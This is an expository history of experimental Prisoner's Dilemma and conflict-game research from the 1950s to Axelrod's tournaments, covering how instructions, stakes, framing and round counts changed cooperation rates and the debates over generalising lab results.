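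Brewer added in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking* (1975) that officials often did not know how a model had produced its information, while the experts who did know took little responsibility for how officials used it. He and Shubik took their criticism of military modelling further in their 1979 book *The War Game*.

The problems persisted after their campaign. *The Base of Sand Problem*, which Davis and Blumenthal first circulated to senior defence officials in 1990, called the Pentagon's approach to combat models "fatally flawed". In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) judged that the central models of combat were still almost entirely unvalidated and that most could never be adequately validated. He still thought analysts could put such models to good use if they worked out what an unvalidated model is good for.

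## Prisoner's Dilemma laboratories, 1958 to 1974

From the late 1950s, university psychologists used the Prisoner's Dilemma to find out what makes people cooperate. Political games and simulations have so many parts that it is hard to tell which produced a result, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has very few. Psychologists could keep the payoff table the same and change the instructions, the number of rounds, the stakes or the story. Lave argued in 1960 that such differences explained why laboratories got different results, and psychologists then began to test them separately.

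Morton Deutsch, a social psychologist funded by the Office of Naval Research, learned of the Prisoner's Dilemma from Howard Raiffa. In his memoir *A Personal Perspective on Social Psychology* (Deutsch, 1999), he recalled that he was probably the first psychologist to use it. The game was so easy to run that "a torrent of studies followed", most of which he thought had no theoretical significance. By the early 1970s, a bibliography of research on this and similar games had more than 1,000 entries (Colman, 1979). Colman's thesis, *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games*, reviews much of this work and adds four experiments.

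### Telling players what to want

Deutsch wanted to know when people trust each other. In his main experiment, published in 1958, he gave players one of three orientations. He instructed cooperative players to care about the other person's welfare as much as their own, individualistic players to care only about their own, and competitive players to do well and also to do better than the other person. He treated choosing to cooperate as a measure of trust. Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa report in *Trust* that 89% of players with cooperative instructions chose to cooperate, compared with only 12.5% of those with competitive instructions.

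All players saw the same payoff table, but those who followed their instructions were playing different games because they had different goals. In the usual table, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a player values both players' points equally. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 to this player and defecting is worth 5. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 2. Cooperation is better in either case, so this player has no dilemma and doesn't need to trust the partner. A player who only wants to finish ahead should always defect, and has no dilemma either.

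Deutsch's result is therefore good evidence that people will adopt a goal when an experimenter asks them to, as we would expect from Orne's subjects, who kept adding numbers when told to, but it is weaker evidence about trust. Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa point out that Deutsch reported no check on whether players had adopted their orientations, though such a large gap suggests that many had.

Other conditions made more difference under Deutsch's individualistic instructions, which leave the dilemma in place. Colman reports that letting players communicate raised cooperation mainly when they were looking after themselves, and had little effect under the cooperative or competitive instructions. This makes sense, because players have little to negotiate when their goals already determine their choices.

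### Three hundred rounds

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, at the University of Michigan, had pairs play the game 300 times and published the results in 1965. According to Colman, slightly more than half the choices in the first round were cooperative. The rate then fell quickly, began to recover between rounds 50 and 150, and was usually back above half by round 300. Later researchers found the same pattern.

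The length of an experiment could thus change its conclusion, and many early experiments were short. An experimenter who stopped after 50 rounds would have seen cooperation collapse and might have concluded that Luce and Raiffa were wrong to expect reasonable people to cooperate in a repeated game, but could have concluded that they were right after continuing to round 300.

Colman notes that players may begin with some goodwill or may not yet understand the payoff table, so the early decline in cooperation may show either growing distrust or growing understanding. The later recovery is easier to explain, because players who know the game well and have lost a lot of money by defecting have good reason to try cooperating.

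Rapoport and Chammah also found that in long runs, pairs of men cooperated about twice as often as pairs of women. The difference did not appear in short runs, and it vanished when a man played with a woman. A researcher who tested only same-sex pairs could easily have mistaken it for a fixed difference between individual men and women. Colman suggests that partners tend to become alike during the game because a player who keeps cooperating with a defector keeps losing.

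### How identical pairs end in opposite states

Partners become alike, but some pairs settle into mutual cooperation and others into mutual defection, and after that they seldom change. Researchers called this "lock-in". It can happen even if every player is identical.

Suppose each player tosses a coin in the first round to decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both make the same choice, they repeat it in every later round. If their choices differ, both toss again. Each time a pair tosses, it has a one in four chance of settling on cooperation, a one in four chance of settling on defection, and an even chance of having to toss again. After five rounds, only one pair in 32 remains unsettled.

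With the same payoffs, players earn 300 points each over 100 rounds if their pair settles immediately into mutual cooperation, and 100 each if it settles into mutual defection. Across many pairs, the average player cooperates half the time and earns about 200 points, but hardly any individual player is close to either average.

Lock-in also magnifies small influences. If friendlier instructions raise each player's chance of cooperating on each toss from 50% to 60%, both players cooperate on 36% of tosses and both defect on 16%. About 69% of pairs (36/52) then end in cooperation, up from 50%. About a fifth of the pairs would have switched from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the rest would not have changed, but an experimenter looking at the average might think that everyone had become somewhat more cooperative.

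For the same reason, a researcher who studies 40 pairs has 40 independent observations, not 80. Colman complains that researchers commonly counted each player separately, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

### A disarmament game with poker chips

In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues (1965) studied what leads a pair to cooperate or not, using 64 pairs of male students. Each player had 20 chips, all white side up, and could turn any number of them to blue. Each chip he turned cost him one unit, worth a fifth of a cent, and gave his partner two. If both players turned all 20, each won 20 units. If neither turned any, they won nothing. If one turned all 20 and his partner turned none, he lost 20 units and his partner won 40.

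Pilisuk and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players could cooperate to different degrees by turning chips. After 55 games, they classified the pairs by how they had played the last five. There were 26 pairs of "Doves", who turned nearly all their chips, 17 pairs of "Hawks", who turned hardly any, and 21 pairs of "Mugwumps" in between. About two thirds of the pairs had settled near one extreme or the other, although the game offered plenty of room for compromise.

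The groups already differed in the first five games, when players in Dove pairs turned an average of 8.5 chips per game, compared with 4.8 in Hawk pairs and 4.2 in Mugwump pairs. Both players contributed to the Doves' higher average. The less cooperative members of Dove pairs averaged 6.6 chips, more than the 5.6 averaged by the more cooperative members of Hawk pairs. If both players turned at least half their chips in the same early game, even once, they were likely to end as Doves. A pair could also end as Doves after only one player did this, but usually only if the partner soon responded.

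By contrast, five personality measures, including willingness to take risks and support for international cooperation, did not distinguish the three groups. One active campaigner for disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense and said the chance of a large gain had been too tempting. Pairs in which both players tolerated ambiguity well were more likely to become Doves, but this was the only clear result among several comparisons, so it may have been due to chance.

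Pilisuk and colleagues saw two possible explanations for lock-in. Early moves might match or clash by chance and then shape the rest of the pair's play, as in the coin example. Or people might differ in how they react to a partner's moves, which a questionnaire about general attitudes would miss. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When the partner is a program that always cooperates, roughly half of players reciprocate fully and half exploit it throughout, and the program's moves cannot explain the difference.

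Half the pairs in the experiment played with plain chips. The others played for the same payoffs, but their chips had missiles on the white side and factories on the blue side, and the experimenters described the game as an arms race. The arms-race framing made almost no difference to how many pairs became Doves, Hawks or Mugwumps.

The other change did make a difference. In a "short" game, players decided in one move. In a "long" game, they reached their decision in 20 small moves, turning at most two chips at a time, and learned nothing about their partner's choice until the end. Pairs who played 15 long games and then 40 short ones were more likely to become Doves than pairs who played the short games first.

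Pilisuk and colleagues guessed that the slower pace gave players time to rethink the conflict, but they acknowledged that a player who starts fully armed and has 20 opportunities to act may disarm just to have something to do. This cannot have affected the final classification directly, because the pairs who began with short games finished with long ones and should have shown the same effect by the end. It could still have produced some early cooperation in the pairs who began with long games, which then persisted. Starting some players with all their chips blue would have helped to separate the two explanations.

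### Playing for money

Most early subjects played for points or pennies. Philip Gallo and Charles McClintock suggested in 1965 that these small stakes might explain why subjects cooperated so little. Cooperating for a hundred rounds is dull, and if the reward is trivial, people may amuse themselves by trying to beat the other player.

Gallo tested this idea in a different game, the trucking game, which Deutsch and Robert Krauss had introduced in 1960. Two players run trucking firms and earn less the longer their deliveries take. Their shortest routes share a one-lane stretch of road, so one truck must wait for the other to pass or take a longer road. In some versions, one or both players have a gate that can block the other's truck. Pairs did best without gates and worst when both players had one. Deutsch and Krauss concluded that people find it harder to reach an agreement when they can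 threaten each other.

Their players were using imaginary money. When Gallo ran a similar game in a study published in 1966, players with imaginary money competed as usual, but those who could win a sizeable amount of real money cooperated far more. This cast doubt on Deutsch and Krauss's conclusion, since people may only use threats so freely when it costs them nothing. Later trucking games with moderately large payments did not support Gallo, however. In any case, Colman considers the game too different from the Prisoner's Dilemma for its results to apply directly. (In a variant that 96 pairs of Scottish students played, Mack (1969), in *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game*, found no difference between pairs of men and pairs of women.)

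Deutsch and two colleagues then tested how money affected play in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, under a Navy contract called "Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries". In *The Effect of Incentive Magnitude on Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Gumpert, Deutsch and Epstein (1967) had 50 pairs play 20 rounds, ten pairs at each of five levels of stakes. Each player won one unit if both cooperated and lost one if both defected. A lone defector won two units and the partner lost two.

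| One unit was worth | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|
| An imaginary dollar | 46% |
| 1 cent | About 38% |
| 5 cents | About 31% |
| 10 cents | About 31% |
| A real dollar | About 31% |

Players with real dollars cooperated less than players with imaginary ones, the opposite of what Gallo and McClintock had predicted. The average pair playing for real money lost $14.80, but would have earned $40 by always cooperating.

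Gumpert and colleagues admitted that their instructions may have inflated cooperation for imaginary money by urging those players to treat winning or losing it as very important. They also recruited players for the two conditions with dollar stakes a year after the others, through a newspaper advertisement, so only those two conditions are properly comparable with each other. Each had ten pairs, and pairs tended to lock into a pattern of play, so a few pairs could have produced much of the difference between the two conditions.

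Gallo and a colleague repeated the experiment twice in 1971, with changes to the design, and players cooperated more for real money. Each laboratory had now obtained the result that supported its earlier position. Other researchers' results were also mixed. According to Colman, one experiment in 1964 and two in 1966 found no effect of rewards, while a 1969 study found that even very small payments produced more cooperation than points did. In a 1968 experiment, real money significantly increased cooperation only among players with competitive instructions. If the effect of money depends on the instructions, laboratories that worded them differently could easily get different results.

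Messé, Bolt and Sawyer (1971), in *Nonstructural determinants of behavior in the replicated prisoner's dilemma game*, separated the effect of reward size from the effects of how clearly the game was explained and how players were recruited, which often vary with it. Clearer explanations and recruiting people to play for money instead of research credit both raised cooperation. The size of the reward had no significant effect. This suggests that some apparent effects of money may come from who volunteers and what they expect to do. But recruitment does not explain the low cooperation in Gumpert and colleagues' experiment, because they too recruited players mainly with money.

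### The story around the table

In a 1974 experiment, J. Richard Eiser and Kum-Kum Bhavnani had 80 people play ten rounds with the same payoff table and varied only what players thought the game was about. One group received only the rules. The others were told that the game simulated economic bargaining, international negotiations, or friendly and unfriendly dealings between individuals. The supposed partner always followed Tit for Tat, cooperating first and then copying the player's previous move.

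Colman reports that the group with only the rules and the economic group cooperated at about the usual rate, while the international and interpersonal groups cooperated significantly more. Eiser and Bhavnani had predicted that economic bargaining would give people an excuse to exploit each other. Because the partner followed a fixed strategy, the difference must have come from the players.

An international setting does not always make people cooperative, since Pilisuk and colleagues' missiles and factories had no such effect. Players may think they are supposed to agree in "negotiations" but see a reason to fear the other side in an arms race. The experiments also differed in length, and Pilisuk and colleagues looked only at where pairs ended up. A story might influence people's first moves but matter less once they can respond to a real partner's behaviour.

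In a small additional experiment in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, O'Grady (1970) found that men cooperated more with a partner they believed to be human than with one they thought was a machine.

Eiser and Bhavnani's players all had a payoff table. Colman wanted to know what happens when a realistic situation replaces the table. Orwant and Orwant had tried this in 1970 with 165 journalism students, who cooperated more in stories about reporters than in abstract games. In one story, two rival reporters at a warehouse fire had a single telephone and ten minutes to their deadline. But nobody had checked whether getting a scoop was worth as much to the students as the 5 points in the matching table, so the stories may have been different games from the abstract ones.

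Colman avoided this by putting numbers into the story. In one experiment, 40 pairs of students at the University of Leicester each played 30 rounds of one of four versions. In three of them, the choices were simply "left" and "right". Players in one version saw a payoff table and earned points. In another they heard the rules and earned up to 60 pence, and in the third they started with 60 pence and tried to keep it. In the fourth version, each player owned a Greek restaurant and decided every week whether to put on a floor show. If neither did, both made one and a half times the standard profit. If both did, they made the standard profit. If only one did, that restaurant made double the standard profit and the other made half. These profits have the same ratios as the 3, 2, 4 and 1 points in the payoff table.

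| Version | Players who cooperated in round 1 | Cooperation over 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff table, points | 7 of 20 | 31% |
| Money to win | 8 of 20 | 32% |
| Money to keep | 9 of 20 | 37% |
| Restaurants | 3 of 20 | 18% |

Restaurant owners cooperated less than the other players taken together, as Colman had predicted. The evidence is moderate, because the planned comparison was statistically significant but a general test for differences among the four versions fell just short of significance.

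Colman also had players rate how pleased they were with each result. If they had cared only about their payoffs, their satisfaction should have followed the payoffs closely, but the average correlation was 0.69, so payoffs accounted for slightly less than half the variation. Many players therefore wanted something besides points or money. The correlation was lowest for the abstract payoff table (0.60) and highest for the restaurants (0.77), though the difference could have been chance. There is no sign here that the abstract version made people concentrate on the payoffs.

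In two further experiments, Colman made the same comparison with a three-person Prisoner's Dilemma and with Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Players were again least cooperative or cautious in the lifelike version. He concluded that experiments using only payoff tables have limited ecological validity.

The results support only the narrower conclusion that these particular stories changed behaviour. In the restaurant game, cooperating means that neither of two business rivals tries to attract customers, which most people would not regard as a duty. It also means doing nothing, while defecting means putting on a show. A lifelike story about two neighbours sharing a well might have raised cooperation above the level found with the payoff table. Colman acknowledged, when discussing a different game, that another story with the same payoffs would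 probably give another result.

### What stayed the same across laboratories

Some effects stayed in the same direction despite all these changes in procedure. Cooperation usually falls when researchers increase the reward for defecting while the other player cooperates. In the broadest test that Colman reviews, which used 15 payoff tables, the correlation between predicted and observed rates of defection was 0.64. Partners who always cooperate or who follow Tit for Tat get more cooperation than partners who always defect.

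Communication usually raises cooperation too, provided the players have something to settle. In a 1970 experiment with 70 rounds, players who could see and hear each other cooperated most, followed by those who could only hear each other, those who could only see each other, and those who could do neither. In an earlier experiment, promises raised cooperation, and more so when breaking them carried a stiff penalty.

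The effects of money, personality and story were much less dependable. Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the strategic problem unchanged, yet one experiment found slightly more cooperation with the lower payoffs and another found less. The overall level of cooperation varied most, from 12.5% to 89% in Deutsch's experiment alone, so a cooperation rate for the Prisoner's Dilemma means little without a description of what the experimenter told the players and how long they played.

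## The dispute over what laboratory games could show, 1967 to 1978

A 1962 review of experimental games covered all 30 experiments published by then. By the late 1970s there were well over 1,000 experiments, and Colman lists 14 more reviews that appeared between 1967 and 1979. The reviewers disagreed about whether the results could apply to real conflicts at all, and whether they needed to.

### Does a competitive player compete elsewhere?

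If play reveals something lasting about a person, someone who defects constantly in a Prisoner's Dilemma should be competitive in other situations too. In 1970 the psychologist Vello Sermat reported four experiments testing this. He took people who had been either highly cooperative or highly competitive in a Prisoner's Dilemma or in Chicken and watched them in a second situation, either another game or a task in which they interpreted pictures face to face with someone else.

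In the second game, the Paddle Game, nearly everyone cooperated. The people who had competed hard in the first game were only slightly more competitive than the others. In the picture task, observers could not tell the two groups apart. Sermat had picked people from the extremes, so even modest consistency in their behaviour should have been fairly easy to see.

Colman considers the evidence irrelevant because neither task resembled the original games. The picture task was not a game and gave people little to compete for. In the Paddle Game, each player could push a paddle forwards, pull it back or leave it in place, giving nine combinations of moves. On some turns nobody could win anything. On the others, one combination paid one unit of money to the first player, another paid one unit to the second, and the other seven paid nothing.

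Colman is wrong to describe those paying turns as a zero-sum game, because players who keep choosing clashing moves both miss money that one of them could have had. Over 100 paying turns, two players who alternate earn 50 units each, while two who always clash earn nothing. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma at least pays something. The players here therefore have a common interest as well as a conflict, and even a very competitive person has a good reason to take turns.

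That probably explains why nearly everyone did. Because almost everyone behaved alike, Sermat had little variation for a person's earlier play to predict. His results are decent evidence that the situation can overwhelm whatever made people compete in the first game, but they do little to show that those people had no lasting tendency to compete.

A player's competitive record in one game may also fail to predict their behavior in another because it depends partly on the partner. Pairs tend to settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In 1970, an experimenter had people play several different games. Half the players kept the same partner, and the other half changed partners after each game. Players who kept their partners behaved consistently from one game to the next, but those who changed partners did not. The consistency seems to have come from the relationship between two players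 rather than from a trait of either one.

Personality tests did not predict play much better. Mack gave 192 Scottish students five tests covering 53 traits, then had them play 30 rounds of a trucking game. Six traits, including emotional stability and cooperativeness, showed some relation to play. Mack measured play in four ways (joint earnings, time taken, concessions and opening choices), which allows 212 comparisons between a trait and a measure. If personality had no effect, about 11 of these would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Mack recommended further study of the six traits, which would have been necessary before anyone relied on them.

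In the best-known positive result, Morton Deutsch found in 1960 that people with authoritarian attitudes were less trustworthy in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Colman reports that later experiments gave conflicting results. Some reviewers thought the game was too restricted for personality to show, or that counting cooperative choices was too crude a measure. Others thought that personality affected the early rounds but that the players' reactions to each other then masked it. Santa Barbara (1972) also concluded that strategy mattered more than personality in determining where a pair settled. Pairs that ended in severe conflict had signalled badly, failed to retaliate against uncooperative moves, or both.

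Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) still described it as unclear whether people behave consistently across mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Even if people do, that alone would not show how they treat colleagues or enemies.

Some kinds of generalization could still hold. Letting people talk might raise cooperation both in a laboratory and in a trade dispute, even if nobody could predict which individuals would cooperate. Sermat and the personality researchers were testing whether individuals behave consistently, while most experimenters wanted to know how changes in circumstances affect people in general.

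### Nemeth and Rapoport on generalizing from games

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, argued in 1972 that the Prisoner's Dilemma was a poor model of bargaining. Real bargainers usually know something about each other, can explain what they want and have reasons for acting beyond a table of numbers. Laboratory subjects often lacked all three. Colman reports that Nemeth attributed their apparently irrational play mainly to "the essential incomprehensibility of the situation", and thought the ban on communication was chiefly to blame.

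When players can't speak, a defection can be a threat, a punishment, an experiment or a mistake, and the other player has to guess which. Alchian and Williams had this trouble in 1950, when one tried to even up the winnings and the other saw it as betrayal.

Some experiments support Nemeth. In 1972, Harold Kelley and Janusz Grzelak had 147 students play a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of 10 to 15. The players had to work out the payoffs from the results of each round, and they cooperated only 32% of the time. Kelley and Grzelak were struck by how little many players had understood, and those who understood more seemed to cooperate more. Messé and colleagues had found that clearer explanations raised cooperation. They argued that earlier experiments that found low cooperation over fewer than 50 rounds were not valid models of real conflict.

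Still, these players had an unusually hard task, because Kelley and Grzelak had not shown them the payoffs. Players who could see the payoff table generally defected more when defecting paid more, and they treated a cooperative partner differently from a hostile one, so they must have understood a good deal. Messé and colleagues also gave too little support for their conclusion. An experiment is not a better model of conflict just because its players cooperate more, since real opponents are often confused about what the other side wants, and some never find out.

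Communication does not always help either. One researcher Colman cites warned that players may use it for deceit and abuse. Nemeth's complaint is strongest against experimenters who claimed to be studying bargaining in general, and weaker against those who wanted to know what happens between rivals who cannot talk, a reasonable question before Washington and Moscow had a hotline.

Anatol Rapoport had already argued that nobody should try to generalize from these games. He edited the gaming section of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* for years, and his own 300-round experiments had shown cooperation collapse and then recover. He thought people's behaviour in an abstract game was worth studying for its own sake, and in 1970 he denied that the same laws govern "both the events in the laboratory and those of the cosmos".

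Rapoport and Nemeth therefore agreed that laboratory results could not simply be applied to the outside world, but only Nemeth thought this deprived the research of most of its interest. Rapoport's position is consistent, but it would have surprised some of the sponsors. The Navy, for example, had paid for Deutsch's research on cooperation between adversaries, presumably to learn about real adversaries rather than students.

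Even if we learn nothing about conflict from a game, one use for it is to test theories of how people choose, though the result depends on the kind of theory. Rapoport (1985), in *Uses of Experimental Games*, later distinguished descriptive theories, about what people do, from prescriptive ones, about what they should do, and noted that the two overlap.

An experiment that Richard Brayer published in 1964 shows why the distinction matters. Brayer gave 100 students 90 different zero-sum games, with three plays of each. According to game theory, players should make the minimax choice in such games, the one whose worst possible result is least bad. Students made this choice an average of 2.75 times out of three against an opponent who always made it, but only 0.59 times against one who chose at random.

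The minimax rule described the students' behavior very poorly in the second case. But the students were right to abandon it, because another choice paid more on average against a random opponent. An experimenter who counted every departure from minimax as an error, as some did, would have mistaken sensible play for irrationality.

### Pruitt and Kimmel's theory of cooperation

Rapoport was content to leave games in the laboratory, but Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel thought researchers should try to apply the results outside it. In *Twenty Years of Experimental Gaming* (1977), they complained that most experimenters had neglected both theory and the question of where their results applied. They believed in a "continuity between the laboratory and the real world", and argued that working out where a finding would stop holding was a good way to find new hypotheses to test.

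They also proposed goal/expectation theory, which holds that people cooperate when they have the goal of mutual cooperation and expect the other player to cooperate. Someone who has the goal but expects betrayal will defect in self-defence, while someone who expects cooperation but doesn't share the goal will take advantage of it.

Even a purely selfish player may adopt this goal after discovering that the other player won't put up with being exploited.

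The two conditions work together. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and a player values mutual cooperation at *g* points more than the 3 it earns. The extra value may come from satisfaction, or from the further cooperation it makes possible in later rounds. If *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth *p*(3 + *g*) and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Cooperating is better when *p*(*g* − 1) is greater than 1.

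If *g* is 3, the player should cooperate whenever the partner is more likely than not to do so. If *g* is 1 or less, no amount of confidence in the partner is enough. If *p* is only 0.25, *g* has to be more than 5. (This is a simple illustration of the idea, not Pruitt and Kimmel's own formula.)

The theory explains several results that otherwise look unrelated. In Deutsch's 1960 experiment, people played once normally and then again after the other player had promised to cooperate. Those who had cooperated the first time usually did so again, while those who had defected usually exploited the promise. The promise led everyone to expect cooperation from the other player, but it did not give the defectors the goal of cooperating themselves.

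Researchers had also found that the order of a partner's moves mattered. A "reformed sinner" is a programmed partner that first defects, then cooperates unconditionally and finally switches to Tit for Tat. A "lapsed saint" skips the hostile opening. Colman reports that players kept cooperating for many rounds with reformed sinners, but not with lapsed saints. On Pruitt and Kimmel's theory, players learn from the hostile opening that exploitation will not work, so they adopt the goal of mutual cooperation. The unconditional cooperation that follows leads them to expect that their partner will cooperate. Players facing a lapsed saint also come to expect cooperation, but they have no reason yet to stop exploiting their partner.

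The way payoffs were presented also mattered. Experimenters can split a payoff table into what each choice gives the player and what it gives the partner. Suppose each player gets 12 points for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 18 and the partner gets nothing. Here are two ways of splitting that table.

| | First version: to me | First version: to partner | Second version: to me | Second version: to partner |
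|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| **I defect** | 12 | −6 | 6 | 0 |

Each player's payoff is the sum of what he gives himself and what his partner gives him. When both cooperate, each gets 6 from himself and 6 from his partner in the first version, and nothing from himself and 12 from his partner in the second. Both versions produce the original payoffs for every pair of choices.

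People cooperate unusually often when the presentation shows their best results coming from the partner's cooperation, as in the second version. They also return cooperation quickly and retaliate slowly. Pruitt and Kimmel suggested that this presentation draws attention to how much each player depends on the other, and so encourages the goal of mutual cooperation. Standard game theory has no explanation for the difference, since the game is the same in both versions.

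Robyn Dawes and two colleagues studied players' expectations in 1977, using 284 people in groups of five to eight. A player's own cooperation correlated at 0.60 with how much cooperation that player predicted from the others, and defectors predicted four times as much defection as cooperators did. Discussing the game raised cooperation, but discussing an irrelevant topic did not. This fits the theory, because players learn little about what the others will do by talking about something else.

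The causation could run the other way, though. People who have already decided to defect may assume that others think as they do, or may find it comfortable to believe that everyone else is selfish.

A more general weakness is that the theory came after most of the results it explains. We can't observe players' goals, and if we infer them from whether the players cooperated, the theory can explain any result. For example, if real money raises cooperation, we can say that it made players care about the joint reward, or, if cooperation falls, that it made them more afraid of betrayal.

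A proper test would vary the goal and the expectation separately and predict the result for all four combinations. Cooperation should be high only when both are present. Deutsch's promise comes fairly close to varying the expectation separately, but he did not randomly assign people to be cooperative or suspicious in the first round.

### Schlenker and Bonoma's defence

Schlenker and Bonoma (1978), in *Fun and Games*, tried to settle what critics of gaming could reasonably demand. Supporters had defended games as models of real conflicts, sources of new ideas, ways to separate rational solutions from psychological and social influences, and simple tools for testing hypotheses. Critics replied that the results were trivial and perhaps not reproducible, that choices did not reveal motives, that researchers generalized too freely, and that the games were static and unlike natural conflicts.

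Barry Schlenker and Thomas Bonoma sorted these criticisms into questions of internal, external and ecological validity, and judged the ecological ones the most powerful. These distinctions are useful because the criticisms call for different remedies. Researchers should repeat an experiment under the same conditions if its result does not recur, and find out what a player expected if a defection could mean either greed or fear. A more realistic setting would not solve either problem.

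They then argued that theories of conflict should be judged by how well they match the world, but that the games used to study conflict should not. On this view, an experiment on strangers playing for pennies can test a theory without resembling an arms race, as long as it gives the theory a fair chance to fail. To find out whether the theory also holds for arms races, researchers have to study arms races.

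Experiments on duels are a good example of the research this defence covers. Two players approach each other with a limited number of shots, and their accuracy rises from zero to certainty as they get closer. Firing early risks a miss, and waiting risks being hit. Colman reports that across 34 versions of the game, the average time at which players fired correlated at 0.959 with the time that game theory prescribes. This is an impressive result, although the correlation would still be high if players always fired a little too early. The players were not real gunfighters, but that is not a flaw in the experiments. If real gunfighters panicked, that would only limit the theory's scope.

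The same reasoning applies to Pruitt and Kimmel. Their theory implies that inspections should help two governments that both want to limit their weapons, because each can then expect the other to comply, but should do little if one government only wants an advantage. Students playing for pennies can provide evidence for the theory. Applying it to inspections also requires evidence that it holds for governments, but doesn't require students to resemble foreign ministers.

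But the defence assumes that there is a theory to test, and Pruitt and Kimmel complained that experimenters had neglected theory. It also requires the laboratory to create the conditions the theory describes, and to that extent realism still matters. If a theory is about people who fear each other, the players have to be afraid of something, and losing three cents may not be enough.

Supporters could also dismiss every failure outside the laboratory as beyond the theory's limits, and then nothing would ever count against the theory. To prevent this, they need to say in advance where those limits are.

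The argument cannot be used to defend a forecast taken directly from play. When General Wheeler's team escalated in a SIGMA game and someone concluded that Hanoi would do the same, the forecast depended on how closely Wheeler resembled Hanoi. The same is true if an official reads that players with real dollars cooperated 31% of the time and expects a rival to cooperate about as often. Neither forecast is based on a general theory, so any relevant difference between the players and the people they represent counts directly against it.

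Schlenker and Bonoma proposed "boundary experiments" to find out where a hypothesis stops holding, and did not claim that theories would carry over automatically. The psychologist Young had tried something similar in 1977, when 60 people played 12 rounds of either an abstract game or one with a story. The story cast the player as the captain of a football team, deciding how much to tell the coach about an unhappy teammate. Young expected the story to raise cooperation by reminding people of their obligations, but it lowered cooperation.

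Colman shows that neither version was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players of the story version gave mutual cooperation an average rating of 6.04 and exploiting the other's cooperation only 4.04, so they had no temptation to exploit. They rated mutual defection (3.12) above cooperating alone (2.11), so the only good reason to defect was fear that the other player would. The coach also replied after hearing the captain's decision, so the choices were not simultaneous.

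Among more than 1,000 published experiments on games, Colman found only five that tried to compare play in an abstract game with behaviour in something more lifelike, and two of the five were Young's and Sermat's.

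## Axelrod's tournaments and real rivalries, since 1980

In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, set out to learn how to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma well. Hundreds of experiments had recorded how people do play it. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, thought they offered little advice, because nearly all the players were seeing the game for the first time. He therefore invited experts to write programs that would play it for them. (Researchers have since held similar tournaments among language models.)

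Tit for Tat won Axelrod's first tournament and then a larger second one. He applied the result to soldiers in the trenches and hoped it would help with relations between the superpowers. Extending it to the superpowers requires three separate inferences: that Tit for Tat would do well against programs that were not in the tournaments, that people respond to it as programs do, and that states respond as people do.

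### The two tournaments

For the first tournament, game theorists from five disciplines submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that cooperated or defected at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself for exactly 200 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Axelrod ran the tournament five times and ranked the programs by their average points per match. In a match, each program gets 600 points if both always cooperate and 200 if both always defect.

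Anatol Rapoport, who had run the 300-round experiments with Chammah, submitted Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, which came first with an average of 504 points. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect, or at least not before the last couple of rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other programs averaged 401.

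Axelrod sent his analysis to everyone who entered the second tournament, which he advertised in magazines for computer hobbyists. He received 62 entries from six countries, one of them from a ten-year-old. To keep programs from planning for the last round, he announced that each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last. In practice he drew five match lengths beforehand, averaging 151 rounds, and had every pair play all five. Everyone knew Tit for Tat had won the first tournament, and anyone could submit it again, but only Rapoport did, and it won again.

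Some entrants in the second tournament relied too much on the results of the first. Axelrod had pointed out that Tit for Two Tats, a more forgiving program that defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it finished 24th. One of its opponents, Tester, defects in the first round to check whether the other program retaliates. If the other program doesn't, Tester soon settles into defecting every other round. Tit for Two Tats never retaliates against this pattern, so it averages 1.5 points per round while Tester averages 4. Tit for Tat retaliates in round 2, and Tester then backs down and plays Tit for Tat itself.

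### Winning a tournament without winning a match

Here is a six-round match between Tit for Tat and an opponent that defects three times.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent's move** | C | D | C | C | D | D | |
| **Tit for Tat's move** | C | C | D | C | C | D | |
| **Opponent's points** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| **Tit for Tat's points** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

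A player who defects while the other cooperates gains 5 points on the other, and neither gains when both make the same move. Tit for Tat answers each defection with its own one round later and so catches up, unless the defection comes in the last round. It therefore ties if the opponent cooperates in the last round, loses by exactly 5 points if the opponent defects, and can never win a match.

Tit for Tat can still win a tournament, because a program's score is its total points over all matches. Suppose Tit for Tat, Tit for Two Tats and a program that always defects play one another for ten rounds each.

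| | Against Tit for Tat | Against Tit for Two Tats | Against Always Defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | – | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| **Tit for Two Tats** | 30 | – | 8 | 38 |
| **Always Defect** | 14 | 18 | – | 32 |

Always Defect outscores each opponent in their individual match but finishes last in total points. If a program that always cooperates replaces Tit for Two Tats, Always Defect scores 50 points against it and wins with 64 points to Tit for Tat's 39.

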